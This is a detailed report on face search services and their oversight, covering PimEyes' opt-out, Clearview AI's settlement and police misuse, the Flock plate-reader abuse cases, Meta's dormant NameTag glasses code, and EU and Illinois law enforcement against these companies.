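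Gobronidze explained that opting out doesn't prevent searches for a face. It removes the pictures that are highly similar to the submitted one at the time of the request. In terms of embeddings, the company seems to compute t from the submitted photograph and hide every stored picture xᵢ for which

‖t − xᵢ‖ < δ

where δ is a small distance. Pictures from other periods of a person's life, or with poor lighting, may lie further away and remain visible. A larger δ would hide more of them, but it would also hide pictures of lookalikes who never asked to leave. Because the company applies the rule once, it doesn't cover pictures that its crawler finds later. Gobronidze therefore advised people to opt out regularly, using several photographs.

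Suppose the opt-out removes 36 of a woman's 40 pictures from the index. If websites then add two pictures of her a month, 16 will be visible after half a year, and a searcher may need only one that appears with her name.

PimEyes could also hide new pictures of people who opt out by keeping their face templates and checking the results of every search against them. But the company would then have to store the face templates of the very people who had asked to be left out, and Gobronidze has said that it doesn't keep opt-out information.

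Allyn reports, in less detail, that opting out of PimEyes did not always remove a person in tests. DeleteMe, which sells removal services, warns that people who opt out can no longer use PimEyes to search for themselves. If so, they lose a simple way to check whether the opt-out worked. The Times's search in 2022 did return results after an opt-out, so PimEyes may have changed its system, or the warning may describe how the system is supposed to work.

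PimEyes also has a financial reason not to make free removal too easy. The Times reported that most of the company's income came from subscribers to its PROtect plans, which include help getting photographs taken down from other websites. PimEyes had a free tool for deleting individual results from its index, but did not advertise it prominently.

Opting out of one service doesn't affect the others. If each of the nine services in Silverman's survey had an opt-out that worked 90% of the time, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all nine requests worked would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If each request had to be repeated every three months, a person would have to send 36 a year.

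The closest systematic evidence on opting out comes from people-search sites. According to Consumer Reports' *Data Defense Evaluating People Search Site Removal Services*, some of these sites demand a driver's licence number or a current phone number from people who want their information removed, and sometimes take weeks or months to remove it, or never do. Consumer Reports also tested companies that send removal requests on a customer's behalf, starting with 332 instances of information about 28 participants on 13 sites. The amount of information about each participant fell, but after four months every participant still appeared on some of the sites (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *People-Search Site Removal Services Largely Ineffective*). Face search services may do better or worse, but someone trying to opt out of them also has to deal with many companies and no central list.

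Many people never request removal. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a paper on a large collection of images scraped from the web, notes that critics often don't regard an opt-out as meaningful consent, because people must first know that the collection includes them. This is a particular problem for bystanders in other people's photographs, who may not know that the pictures exist. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union has argued that if face search systems are going to exist, they should include only people who opt in. This would ensure that people know they are included, but it would also remove most of the index.

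### ClarityCheck

ClarityCheck, the lookup service that left millions of uploaded pictures exposed in 2026, relied on its customers' word that they had the right to upload a picture. 9to5Mac reported that Fowler, who found the exposed files, was extremely sceptical of this safeguard because people don't usually need to identify themselves or people they already know. The company's blog included advice on finding someone on a dating app without matching with them.

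ClarityCheck says it offers an ordinary image search. Arntz accepts that this differs technically from face recognition, but doubts that the difference matters to someone whose picture ends up in an unsecured database.

ClarityCheck stated in its terms that it deleted uploaded pictures after 14 days, but Fowler found files with older timestamps. The company did not address the older files in its statement to Wired. A second flaw exposed possible email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses (The Next Web's *A "private and secure" face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed*). The reports did not link these details to the exposed photographs.

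The nine million files don't represent nine million people, because some were cropped or resized copies. Fowler found no evidence that anyone had misused them and did not accuse the company of wrongdoing, but he couldn't rule out that others had downloaded them, since he had no access logs. 9to5Mac says the files were exposed for several months, while Information Security Buzz says the period is unknown.

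The leak illustrates a general problem with detecting abuse. Keeping pictures lets a service work out later whom a stalker searched for, but it also creates a collection of faces that other people may steal. A company could reduce the risk by keeping only encrypted embeddings for a short time, although these still contain information about faces.

### Rules at other services

Services have different rules about whom customers may search for, and their advertising doesn't always match those rules. For example, the *Terms of Service* (2026) of FaceSearch, a newer service, say that customers must have "the required rights and permissions" and may not harass or stalk people, but the terms don't limit them to searching for their own faces.

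| Service | Whom customers may search for | What they must do first | What the company advertises |
|---|---|---|---|
| PimEyes | Themselves | Start a search, which counts as agreeing to the terms | Monitoring one's own pictures, and searches for investigators |
| FaceCheck.ID | Other people, at the company's own invitation | Tick a box to accept the terms | Checking dates, business contacts and suspected criminals |
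| FaceSearch | Anyone, with the "required rights and permissions" | Pass a check that they are human | Finding where one's own face appears |
| ClarityCheck | People in pictures they have a right to upload | Confirm that right | Identifying anyone in a photo |

A ban on stalking prohibits the harmful behaviour and still allows searches by a journalist or a woman checking a date. But a company can't tell from a photograph what the customer intends, so it can usually enforce the ban only after someone has complained. Although a rule that customers may search only for themselves forbids many harmless searches, a company could enforce it in advance by comparing the customer's face with the one in the photograph. PimEyes has this rule but does not compare the faces.

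On its home page, FaceCheck.ID also forbids customers from using its results to make decisions about credit, employment, insurance or tenants. This rule could help people the service wrongly matches with a criminal, but an employer who ignored it would be unlikely to tell the applicant.

Silverman's survey suggests that it is hard even to find out what some companies do. Only Lenso.ai, ProFaceFinder, PimEyes and Faceagle replied, so for the other five he had to rely on their websites and other public information. He found that one service had used misleading photographs in its customer testimonials. If a company ignores an opt-out request and won't say who owns it, the person who made the request may not know whom to complain to.

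New services have continued to appear since that survey. FaceSearch's terms are dated 24 July 2026. Its home page, *Find where your face appears online*, offers a few free searches without an account and paid plans from $5 a week. It lists the same six kinds of source as FaceCheck.ID, including mugshots, social media and sex-offender registers. FaceCheck.ID sells access to its search through an API, so FaceSearch may be reselling that search, or it may simply have copied the list. In August 2026, *Face Search* (Mazi, 2026) described a service with almost the same name as FaceSearch that sells one-off credits and shows customers a preview before they pay.

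If some newcomers resell an older company's search, they would need little more than a website and a way to take payment, and they could set weaker rules for their customers. But the older company could require all its resellers to verify users, or apply its own block on children's faces and its own opt-out list to every search they send. It would have no such control over a service with its own index, and people who had opted out elsewhere would have to find that service and opt out again.

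## Vetted access and withheld products

A company has more control than PimEyes does if it approves each customer before the first search, as Clearview AI now does, or if it never sells the search, as Google decided in 2011. But an approved customer can still misuse the search, for example to find a former partner, and a company that withholds a product can't stop its rivals from selling one.

### Clearview AI's first users

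Some of Clearview's early users had no connection to policing, including some of its investors and their friends. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that a supermarket owner with access to the app saw his daughter in a Manhattan restaurant with a man he didn't know. He had a waiter photograph the pair without the man's knowledge, uploaded the picture and learned the man's name and that he was a venture capitalist. Nobody came to harm, but a stalker could have used the app in the same way.

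Police officers got access almost as easily. Clearview gave individual officers free trials, hoping they would persuade their departments to pay. In February 2020, BuzzFeed News found from leaked company records that the app had reached more than 2,200 organisations in 27 countries, including the retailers Macy's and Walmart. In 2021 it published a list of 1,803 American public bodies whose employees appeared in the records. Of these, 335 confirmed that employees had used or tested the software, 210 denied it, and 1,258 declined to comment or didn't reply. In many cases managers hadn't known about the use, so a department's denial was weak evidence that its officers hadn't used the app.

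Canada's privacy commissioner found a similar lack of control at the national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The force first denied using Clearview, then said it used the app mainly to identify victims of online child abuse. The commissioner found that only about 6% of its searches seemed to be for that purpose, and that the force could not account for about 85% of them. Some of the unexplained searches may have been tests on colleagues' faces, but without records nobody could distinguish those from personal misuse, such as looking up a neighbour.

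Clearview could see what officers searched for. In 2019, when Hill was preparing the Times's first article on the company, she asked several officers to run her photograph. Company representatives soon phoned them to ask whether they were talking to the media, so Clearview evidently could notice a suspicious search at the time.

### The 2022 settlement

The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in an Illinois court in May 2020 under the state's law on biometric data. The other plaintiffs included groups that work with sex workers and with survivors of domestic and sexual violence, who have particular reason to fear being found. Earlier that month, Clearview had told another court that it was closing the accounts of customers outside government.

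The parties settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals paid or free access to its face database. It agreed to stop offering trials to individual officers without their employers' knowledge. For five years it also had to refuse all customers in Illinois, including state and local police, and try to filter out photographs taken in the state. Illinois residents got a form for blocking their faces from search results. Like PimEyes' opt-out, it requires them to submit a photograph.

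Clearview's lawyers said that the settlement required no material change to the business, which was largely true because the company had already withdrawn from private customers. But without the settlement, Clearview could have returned to the private market whenever a new investor or a bad year made it attractive. Now it could do so only by breaching a court-approved agreement. For someone hiding from a violent partner, this is probably the most valuable limit anyone has placed on a face search company, because it keeps the largest known collection of faces out of the partner's reach.

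However, the agreement doesn't protect people from government users outside Illinois, and its five-year terms expire in 2027. Illinois police forces could then become customers again unless state law or a new agreement prevents it.

### Personal and unauthorised searches

Clearview's customers are now mainly police forces and other government agencies. It has also offered access to public defenders, after a defence lawyer in Florida used it to find a witness who could clear his client. The company requires users to enter a case number and type of crime before each search, and lets an administrator at each agency review colleagues' searches. It tells customers to treat a match as a lead and confirm it by other means.

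The best-documented personal misuse under these rules was in Evansville, Indiana. In 2024 the city's police department reviewed its use of Clearview before renewing the contract and noticed that one officer had run far more searches than his caseload would require. He had entered real case numbers, but many of the pictures came from social media and had nothing to do with the cases. The chief recommended dismissing him, and he resigned.

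The case number requirement therefore did not stop him, though the log behind it gave him away. He was also easy to catch because he searched so often. Suppose a supervisor checks a random 5% of searches and, because the case numbers are genuine, recognises only half of the personal ones in the sample. Each personal search then has a 2.5% chance of discovery. If an officer makes n of them, the chance that the supervisor discovers at least one is

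1 − 0.975ⁿ

In this invented example, an officer who runs 100 improper searches has a 92% chance of being caught. One who runs three, which may be enough to identify a woman he saw in a bar, has about a 7% chance. Heavy misuse would remain easier to detect than occasional misuse under most assumptions. A supervisor could narrow the gap by comparing every uploaded picture with the case file, but that would take much more work.

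Other searches were work-related but broke or got around the rules of the officer's own department. The New York Police Department largely limits its face searches to arrest and parole photographs. The news site The City reported in July 2025 that a city fire marshal had used Clearview in 2024 to help police identify a student at a pro-Palestinian protest. The marshal's messages came to light in the criminal case against the student, which a judge dismissed. The Washington Post found in 2024 that San Francisco's police, whose city bans face recognition, had asked outside agencies for searches at least five times, and that Austin's police had received results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times.

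When one agency runs a search for another, an administrator at the first would see an authorised user helping colleagues with a real investigation, and the agency that asked would have no record of the search in its own log. The settlement's ban on secret trial accounts doesn't cover these searches, because they are run from approved accounts.

### Flock's licence plate logs

Few Clearview searches made for personal reasons have become public, but police use of licence plate cameras suggests that this should give little reassurance. Flock Safety sells American police forces access to roadside cameras that scan and catalogue billions of plates a month, according to TechSpot's *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras*. Like Clearview, it sells to approved agencies and logs their searches.

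In 2026 the Washington Post counted at least 50 law enforcement officers who faced charges or accusations of misusing Flock or other systems, in some cases to spy on former partners and romantic interests. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that the Post's reporting led two officers' departments to discipline them. Those departments and many others had failed to do basic oversight. Flock then said it would require stricter oversight.

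The count mixes accusations with criminal charges and covers more than one company's product, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for Flock. It is also a minimum. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) describes more than 100 incidents catalogued by the Institute for Justice, a campaigning law firm that opposes much of this surveillance. That total also includes wrongful stops and use by people outside law enforcement. The firm's narrower count, of police who stalked romantic interests with plate readers, grew from at least 14 in April to "dozens" by August (Ingraham, *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, 2026). Such a rapid increase is probably due more to people looking for cases than to officers changing their behaviour in four months.

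Many of the recent misuse cases began with a review of search logs. Charles (2026), in *You Won't Believe How Police Are Using Surveillance Cameras*, collects several from local reports and police statements. A sheriff's deputy in Habersham County, Georgia, lost his job and faced arrest in July 2026 after an internal audit showed searches involving someone he had a personal relationship with. In Albany, Georgia, an audit led the police department to call in state investigators on 25 June, who announced the arrests of five former officers on 6 July. Five officers have also been accused in Indianapolis, where the police chief said their conduct had "crossed into criminal" territory, according to Parks (2026), in *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers*.

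These departments could find the misuse within days once they looked, so the evidence had been available all along. Telling officers the rules had also achieved little in at least one force. *'I Saw a Shiny Thing'* (Koebler, 2026) describes body camera footage about an officer who used a plate reader to stalk a woman. In the footage, someone complains of having told officers "over and over again" not to look up attractive women.

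Flock may attract more personal misuse than Clearview. An officer who wants to follow a former girlfriend already knows her name and often her plate, and a plate search shows where her car has been and when. Clearview is more useful for identifying strangers. Misuse of plate searches is also easier to detect, because a supervisor can look up whose car it was but may not recognise a face in an old search. The smaller number of known Clearview cases could therefore reflect less misuse, or misuse that is harder to recognise.

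Access agreements between forces widen the problem by adding users whom the agency that owns the cameras has never met, and whose reasons it can't easily check. Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, don't own Flock cameras but can search other agencies' data. One of their officers was arrested in July on a charge of running an unauthorised search.

### What Google and Microsoft hold back

Google built its own face search before PimEyes or Clearview existed, but did not release it. Eric Schmidt, then its executive chairman, told a conference in 2011 that the company had withheld the technology because people could use it in very bad ways as well as good ones. He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop.

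Google offers face matching but has withheld a tool for searching strangers' faces. Google Photos groups pictures by face only within the user's own library. Google Lens searches the web, but when a picture is mostly of a person, it may show a notice that results for people are limited. It can still return copies of that picture. If someone uses the same portrait on a dating profile and a staff page, a search for copies can link the two, so the lack of face search gives that person little protection.

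Microsoft's Bing also searches for copies and similar pictures. When Microsoft added image questions to its Bing chatbot in 2023, it blurred faces before the model analysed them. Since June 2022, new business customers have had to apply and explain their intended use before they can identify faces with Microsoft's cloud service. Customers supply their own gallery, such as photos of a company's employees, so even a dishonest applicant wouldn't get an index of the web.

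The arrangement depends on both companies continuing to think the risk outweighs the revenue. Neither is short of money, and a large company has more to lose from a scandal than a service with 12 staff does. That may be why the firms best equipped to build a public face search have left it to small ones.

### Facebook's closure and return

Facebook used face recognition to suggest whom users should tag in photographs. In November 2021, when more than a third of its daily users had opted in, it announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's face templates.

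The closure removed an unusual gallery in which nearly every template came with a name, so the second and third links in the chain would have been a single step. It did not remove the photographs. Clearview had already copied pictures from public Facebook pages, and deleting Facebook's templates did not affect those copies.

The company, by then called Meta, began testing face recognition again in October 2024 for two narrower uses. One was to detect adverts that misused celebrities' faces, and the other was to check whether a video selfie matched the profile of someone locked out of an account. Meta says it deletes the face data after each comparison. Neither use lets people look up someone else, although both keep the company practised at matching faces.

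Facebook had also tried something much closer to a tool for identifying strangers. The New York Times reported in 2023 that in 2017 a Facebook engineer had demonstrated a cap-mounted phone that named the people he looked at. The company did not release it.

### Meta's NameTag

Meta now sells camera glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. In February 2026 the New York Times reported on internal documents about a planned feature, NameTag, that would let wearers identify people in front of them. Engineers had considered two versions, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). One would recognise only people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, while the other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram.

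The two versions would affect strangers very differently. Suppose the first compared each passer-by with 500 contacts, at the false match rate of one in a million that NIST used in its casino example. A wearer who passed 1,000 strangers a day would get a false alert about once every two days and would otherwise learn nothing about them. The second version might have to search a billion faces. At the same rate, it would produce about 1,000 false matches for each passer-by, so Meta would need much stricter matching. When it worked, though, it would name people the wearer had never met.

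Even the first version could help with stalking. A man who is still connected to a former partner's account would get an alert whenever the glasses recognized her, including in a crowd where he might have missed her.

Objections to the feature came before anyone had found it in a product. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) asked the US Federal Trade Commission and state authorities on 13 February to stop the plan. On 17 March three senators warned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of "stalking, harassment, and targeted intimidation" in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). The accompanying press release, *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology* (2026), acknowledges that face recognition may offer real benefits to blind people. More than 70 advocacy groups also urged Meta to abandon the idea.

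On 4 June, WIRED reported that much of the system was already on people's phones. Its reporters had examined the Meta AI app, which connects the glasses to a phone and had been downloaded more than 50 million times. Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) summarises their findings. Meta had added core parts of NameTag as early as January, including three AI models. One detected faces, another cropped them, and a third turned each into a face template that the app could compare with templates stored on the phone. The app would alert the wearer if it found a match. A May version of the app called the feature "Connections" and invited people to "remember the people you met".

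The system was dormant, and the 50 million downloads don't correspond to 50 million pairs of glasses. But besides helping users remember acquaintances, the code would crop, index and store the faces it failed to recognise. A phone that kept such a record could in principle be used to track an unnamed woman, for example by showing that she had appeared on three Tuesdays.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) confirmed the findings by static analysis, which means reading the code without running it. This is good evidence of what Meta had installed, but it can't show whether Meta's staff had tried the system on real faces, and the company didn't answer that question.

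Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels called the findings "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features. He said that nothing had shipped to consumers and that Meta was "not building a central face database". Both statements can be literally true of a switched-off feature that keeps templates on each phone. They are less reassuring given WIRED's finding, quoted in AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, that the phone's database was configured to receive updates from Meta. If those updates were meant to include face templates, Meta would have had to compute them somewhere first.

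On 5 June, a day after the report, Meta released an update that removed the code (Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*). EFF found that the alerts, models and database were gone. Meta denied that the timing was related to the article (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). The denial is hard to believe, though the company may have planned to remove the code at some point. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said that it had made no final decision about "what to do here, if anything". He also dismissed questions about how the system worked on the ground that "the feature does not exist", PetaPixel reports. Meta declined to answer ten questions from WIRED, including whether it had already built a database of faces and how long the app would keep strangers' faces.

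In August, after the removal, the US patent office published a Meta patent on using face recognition, through a device like its glasses, to identify people and assemble video clips into a highlight reel of the wearer's evening (Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*). Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is better evidence of Meta's interest than of its plans.

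In September, two parents and their children, from Illinois and California, filed a proposed class action against Meta. They allege that the company illegally used children's Facebook and Instagram photographs for NameTag and to train image generators. They want $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Meta says the suit is without merit and misrepresents its work. The plaintiffs will have to show what Meta did with the photographs, because no one can tell from a dormant program on a phone whose faces the company processed.

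Senators Wyden and Markey wrote to Meta again in late October, calling the glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders", and asked for answers by 25 November (Mangalam 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). According to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*, the inquiry concerns sensitive images captured without consent and their use in training AI. That problem is separate from naming strangers, and withholding NameTag doesn't solve it. Engadget reports that influencers have used the glasses to record and harass women, and hobbyists have physically disabled the light that shows when the glasses are filming.

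Publicity worked faster here than the formal requests. EPIC and the senators had written their letters months earlier, when the code was already in the app, and the code disappeared the day after outsiders described it. But outsiders could read the code only because Meta had put it in the app. If Meta had done the matching on its own servers, reporters examining the app might have found only a program that uploaded video.

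### When rivals sell the search

Meta's glasses have been used for face recognition even though Meta withheld the feature. In the I-XRAY project, two students sent video from a pair to PimEyes in 2024, well before anyone found NameTag. A glasses maker has little control over video once it has left the device, and the company that holds the index decides whether to allow the search.

The same limit applies to Clearview. A private person barred from it by the settlement can subscribe to PimEyes the same day, and so can a police officer who wants to avoid his department's logs. Barring private users from Clearview still protects people whose pictures are mainly on social media, because PimEyes says it leaves those sites out. FaceCheck.ID includes them, so the protection holds only if the searcher doesn't try a second service or if that service has a much smaller collection.

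Withholding a product still reduces the number of people who search on a whim. If Meta had turned on a search for strangers, and 1% of the people behind those 50 million downloads had owned the glasses and tried it, 500,000 people would have looked someone up. PimEyes advertises about that many users after years in business. Most of the 500,000 would never have paid for a subscription or connected a camera to another company's search engine.

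## What the law forbids and who enforces it

Meta can choose not to sell face search, but that doesn't stop PimEyes from selling it. A law could bind both companies. Lawmakers can target building a database of faces, offering the search to customers, or misusing the results. A ban on the database protects people before anyone has searched for them, while a law against misuse applies only after a stalker has acted. Europe has laws of all three kinds, but PimEyes was still selling subscriptions in Germany in October 2026.

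### The EU's ban on scraping faces

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned one way of building a face database since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(e) bans any AI system that builds or enlarges a face recognition database by "untargeted scraping" of pictures of faces. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* came out two days later and list four conditions that must all hold:

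1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The purpose is to create or expand a face recognition database.
3. AI tools fill the database by untargeted scraping.
4. The pictures come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

The Commission defines these terms broadly. Any collection that a computer can search quickly counts as a database, even if it is temporary or has purposes other than face recognition. Scraping is untargeted if it takes in whatever faces it finds, like a "vacuum cleaner". A crawler that looks for one fugitive or a known group of trafficking victims is targeted, so this article does not ban it. A company can't avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has everybody, or by skipping websites that have opted out of crawling. Posting your own pictures on social media does not count as agreeing to join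 a face database.

However, the ban doesn't cover scraping without AI, or collections that developers use only to train models and not to recognise anyone. If a company completed its database before February 2025 and has not expanded it since, only data protection law applies. The ban also covers the database but not searches of it, so a customer who uploads a stranger's photograph does not breach it.

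### Whether the ban covers PimEyes

Köver thinks the ban very likely covers PimEyes's technology. PimEyes easily meets most of the conditions. It collects pictures from the open web without knowing whose faces they show, and advertises a search across more than ten billion of them. It might argue that the crawler that downloads pages is ordinary software and not AI, but that would be hard to argue about the program that finds the faces and prepares them for matching.

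One paragraph of the guidelines could help PimEyes. The Commission treats a system that receives a picture and then searches the internet for that face as targeted scraping, and doubts that the matches would form a database. But that seems to describe a program that starts searching only when the customer asks, and PimEyes could not deliver the results it promises in under five seconds without an index it had already built. The guidelines also give an example much closer to its service, in which a company scrapes faces, converts them into mathematical representations and compares each uploaded picture with the stored ones.

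PimEyes could also argue that its database is older than the ban. According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2020), the data protection authority of a German state, the company was already advertising 900 million faces in 2020, up from 100 million in 2018. But PimEyes must still be adding pictures, because it sells alerts about new matches. It now claims more than 50 million index updates a day, though many of these are probably repeat visits to pages already in the index, since 50 million new pictures a day would add up to ten billion in 200 days.

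Location is probably a better defence. German customers use the search, but the company itself uses the scraper, perhaps on computers outside the EU. A regulator could reply that the Act also applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use their system's output, but a court might have to decide whether search results are the scraper's output. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that would decide first, stresses on its *Prohibited practices* page that each case needs its own assessment and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

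### One complaint in Germany

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a service with about 12 staff would probably risk up to 7% of its turnover. The Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented because each member state appoints its own authorities.

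In the summer of 2026, more than a year after the ban took effect, Germany appointed its federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, to enforce it. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes, Köver reports. It can also open an investigation without a complaint and demand documents from the company. When Köver asked, the agency declined to comment on planned or current proceedings, so it may have been investigating.

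A single complaint is poor evidence that few people object, because the agency had only just taken on the job and most people in the index don't know they are there.

The German government has proposed letting the federal police forces and the migration office compare faces with public pictures online. More than a dozen groups objected and suggested that the authorities could end up hiring Clearview AI or PimEyes, according to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*. The EU ban makes no exception for the police, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that it doesn't seem to stop them from searching a database that someone else has already scraped.

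### "Not biometric"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers both the database and the search. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to collect any personal data, and stricter rules apply to biometric data that it uses to identify people. The law firm Finnegan summarises the definition of biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows their unique identification. A photograph in an album doesn't meet this definition, but a face template computed from it normally does.

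Gobronidze says PimEyes has no such data. In Biometric Update's *Pimeyes' new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025), he says the company keeps 3.5 billion "photographic indexes" based on geometric shapes, colour profiles, contrast, saturation and focal length, so by his account the software compares pictures rather than people.

Most of these properties describe the photograph more than the face. If a woman appears in one picture on a sunny beach and in another under office lighting, the colours and contrast will differ, and a search based on them would return other people on beaches. Yet PimEyes found the New York Times journalists in pictures where they wore sunglasses or had turned away. The geometric shapes may explain this, but if they include the shape of the face, the index contains the kind of physical characteristics that the legal definition covers. The company advertises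 "industry-leading facial recognition accuracy" on its home page.

He gives two technical reasons to believe him, and neither is convincing. The first is that PimEyes can't reach 100% accuracy because it doesn't use biometric matching, but biometric systems make mistakes too, as NIST's tests show. The second is that processing the biometric data of billions of people would take as much energy as a small city. But ten billion templates of 500 numbers, at four bytes per number, would take up 20 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. One graphics processor could compute them all in about four months, assuming it handled 1,000 faces a second.

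He also told Blackburn that PimEyes "maintains no database of faceprints tied to identities", which may well be true. A face search engine needs a database of face templates tied to web addresses, and having one would be consistent with his statement. But the GDPR's definition requires only that the data allow someone to single out a person, whether or not the company stores a name. Blackburn (2025) called the distinction "semantic rather than substantive".

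PimEyes might still be breaking the law even if it won this argument. Jasserand, a researcher who studied the French decision against Clearview AI, argues that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting the photographs in the first place, so there was no need to ask whether it could lawfully turn them into biometric data (Biometric Update's *Researcher explores Clearview facial recognition GDPR allegations and enforcement*). PimEyes also collects photographs without asking the people in them. The European Commission goes further and concludes that there is no legal basis for building a face recognition database by untargeted scraping.

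### What the regulators found

The records don't support Gobronidze's claims about data protection. He told Blackburn that after "full cooperation", authorities had found no violations of data protection law, and he described the results in the EU and the UK as proof that the design respects privacy rights.

| Authority | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Complaint in July 2020 | Considered the service unlawful, but closed the case in November 2025 |
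| Baden-Württemberg | Proceedings in May 2021 | On hold in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Case opened in 2022 | Closed in March 2023 without a formal investigation |
| Australia | Inquiries | Closed in September 2024 |

The British case followed the complaint by Big Brother Watch, which accused PimEyes of unlawfully processing the biometric data of millions of people in the UK. According to a reply to a freedom of information request, *IC-228371-K0N0* (2023), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened a case on Carribex Ltd, the company then trading as PimEyes, decided not to investigate formally, and closed the case on 23 March 2023 with "no further action". That decision was not a finding that PimEyes had complied with the law.

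The ICO's reasons are still secret. In 2023 it withheld its records because another authority was investigating PimEyes and disclosure might have discouraged the company from talking. It refused another request for them on 22 December 2025 (ICO's *IC-451044-S1W9* (2025)). The records could contain an analysis that favours PimEyes, but the company would then have good reason to publish whatever it received.

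In Baden-Württemberg, the commissioner Stefan Brink warned when he opened proceedings that people risked losing their anonymity (LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Gesichtserkennung* (2021)). His office told Biometric Update in 2025 that the case was on hold and undecided. The public part of MLex's *PimEyes no longer pursued by Australian privacy watchdog, documents reveal* reports only that the Australian regulator's documents show it stopped pursuing PimEyes.

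The Hamburg authority's decision comes closest to a finding, and it went against the company. The authority issued it in November 2025, so Gobronidze may not have known about it when he wrote to Blackburn on 3 November. He may have been narrowly right that nobody had yet formally found a violation, but he presented unfinished and abandoned cases as approval.

### The Hamburg lawsuit

The Hamburg complaint came from a man who is now a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. He had asked PimEyes to give him access to his data and to delete it. noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, took up his case in 2021 and kept a log of it. In August 2022 the Hamburg authority told noyb that it couldn't enforce a decision against PimEyes. It also said that the Polish authority wasn't responsible, because PimEyes had no office in Poland, but might act if somebody proved that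 PimEyes had one there. In October 2023 noyb sent extracts from the Polish company register and the address PimEyes had used.

The authority closed the complaint two years later. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the authority accepted that PimEyes had acted unlawfully and should have answered the man's requests. But it only sent the company an "information letter", saying that PimEyes was in Dubai and did not respond to enquiries. If that is correct, PimEyes did not give the Hamburg authority its "full cooperation".

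The complainant sued the authority on 30 April 2026, with support from noyb and the Chaos Computer Club. In *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*, a post for the club, kantorkel (2026) writes that the authority closed the case on the mere suspicion that it couldn't have enforced any measures. The authority's concern is reasonable, since an ignored order uses up staff time and may make the authority look weak. But the plaintiff's side says the authority could act without PimEyes's cooperation by freezing the company's money in Europe, requiring its service providers to delete data, or acting against its Georgian managing director personally. German customers pay PimEyes every month, so at least some of its money probably passes through companies that European regulators can reach.

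The authority has also issued an order to a foreign face search company before. In 2021, after an 11-month investigation, it told Clearview AI to delete the same man's biometric profile (Biometric Update's *Delete one person's biometric records, German Data Protection Authority orders Clearview AI*). The case shows that the authority could reach a decision against an American company in under a year. Even if Clearview complied, that would not show that PimEyes would close its business on request, because deleting one profile takes almost no effort.

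If the plaintiff wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint and will probably have to do more than write a letter, but PimEyes will not have to close.

### Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and it lets people sue companies directly instead of relying on a regulator. Photographs are exempt, so PimEyes's argument has more support here than under the GDPR. But a template computed from a photograph is not itself a photograph, and federal judges have let lawsuits over such templates go ahead against Google and Facebook.

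At $1,000 for each negligent violation, a company that scanned the faces of 100,000 Illinois residents without consent could owe them $100 million in damages, assuming one violation each. PimEyes gives this law as its reason for not serving Illinois, which is odd because the company says it has no biometric data. It may want to avoid the cost of defending a lawsuit, even if it would win.

The Cook County State's Attorney's office found the service working in Illinois anyway and wrote that this "may constitute a violation" of the Act. It told anyone who felt deceived to contact its fraud unit, but announced no case of its own.

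### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

European regulators have done far more about Clearview AI, whose service closely resembles the Commission's example of a banned database. The Future of Privacy Forum lists fines of €20 million in Italy in February 2022, €20 million in France that October, and €30 million in the Netherlands in September 2024. The authorities found that the company had no legal basis for collecting the data, processed sensitive data unlawfully and failed to honour people's rights to see and delete their data. Italy also banned further collection and ordered the company to erase the data it held on people there.

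The UK fined Clearview AI £7.55 million in 2022, down from a proposed £17 million, and ordered it to delete pictures of UK residents (IAPP, *ICO lowers Clearview AI fine to 7.55M GBP*). A tribunal then overturned the penalty (Gikay, *What is the EU doing on AI facial-scraping recognition*). A higher tribunal later reversed that ruling and held that the GDPR does apply to Clearview's processing, according to Signal Census, a website about web scraping. The tribunals have therefore spent years deciding whether the regulator had any power over the company.

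Clearview has paid none of these fines. Osano's newsletter *Clearview AI criminal penalties* puts the total at more than €100 million and says European authorities have no way to enforce fines on an American company. Osano sells privacy compliance software, so it isn't a neutral source, but Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces") also describes the case as a test of the GDPR that is going badly.

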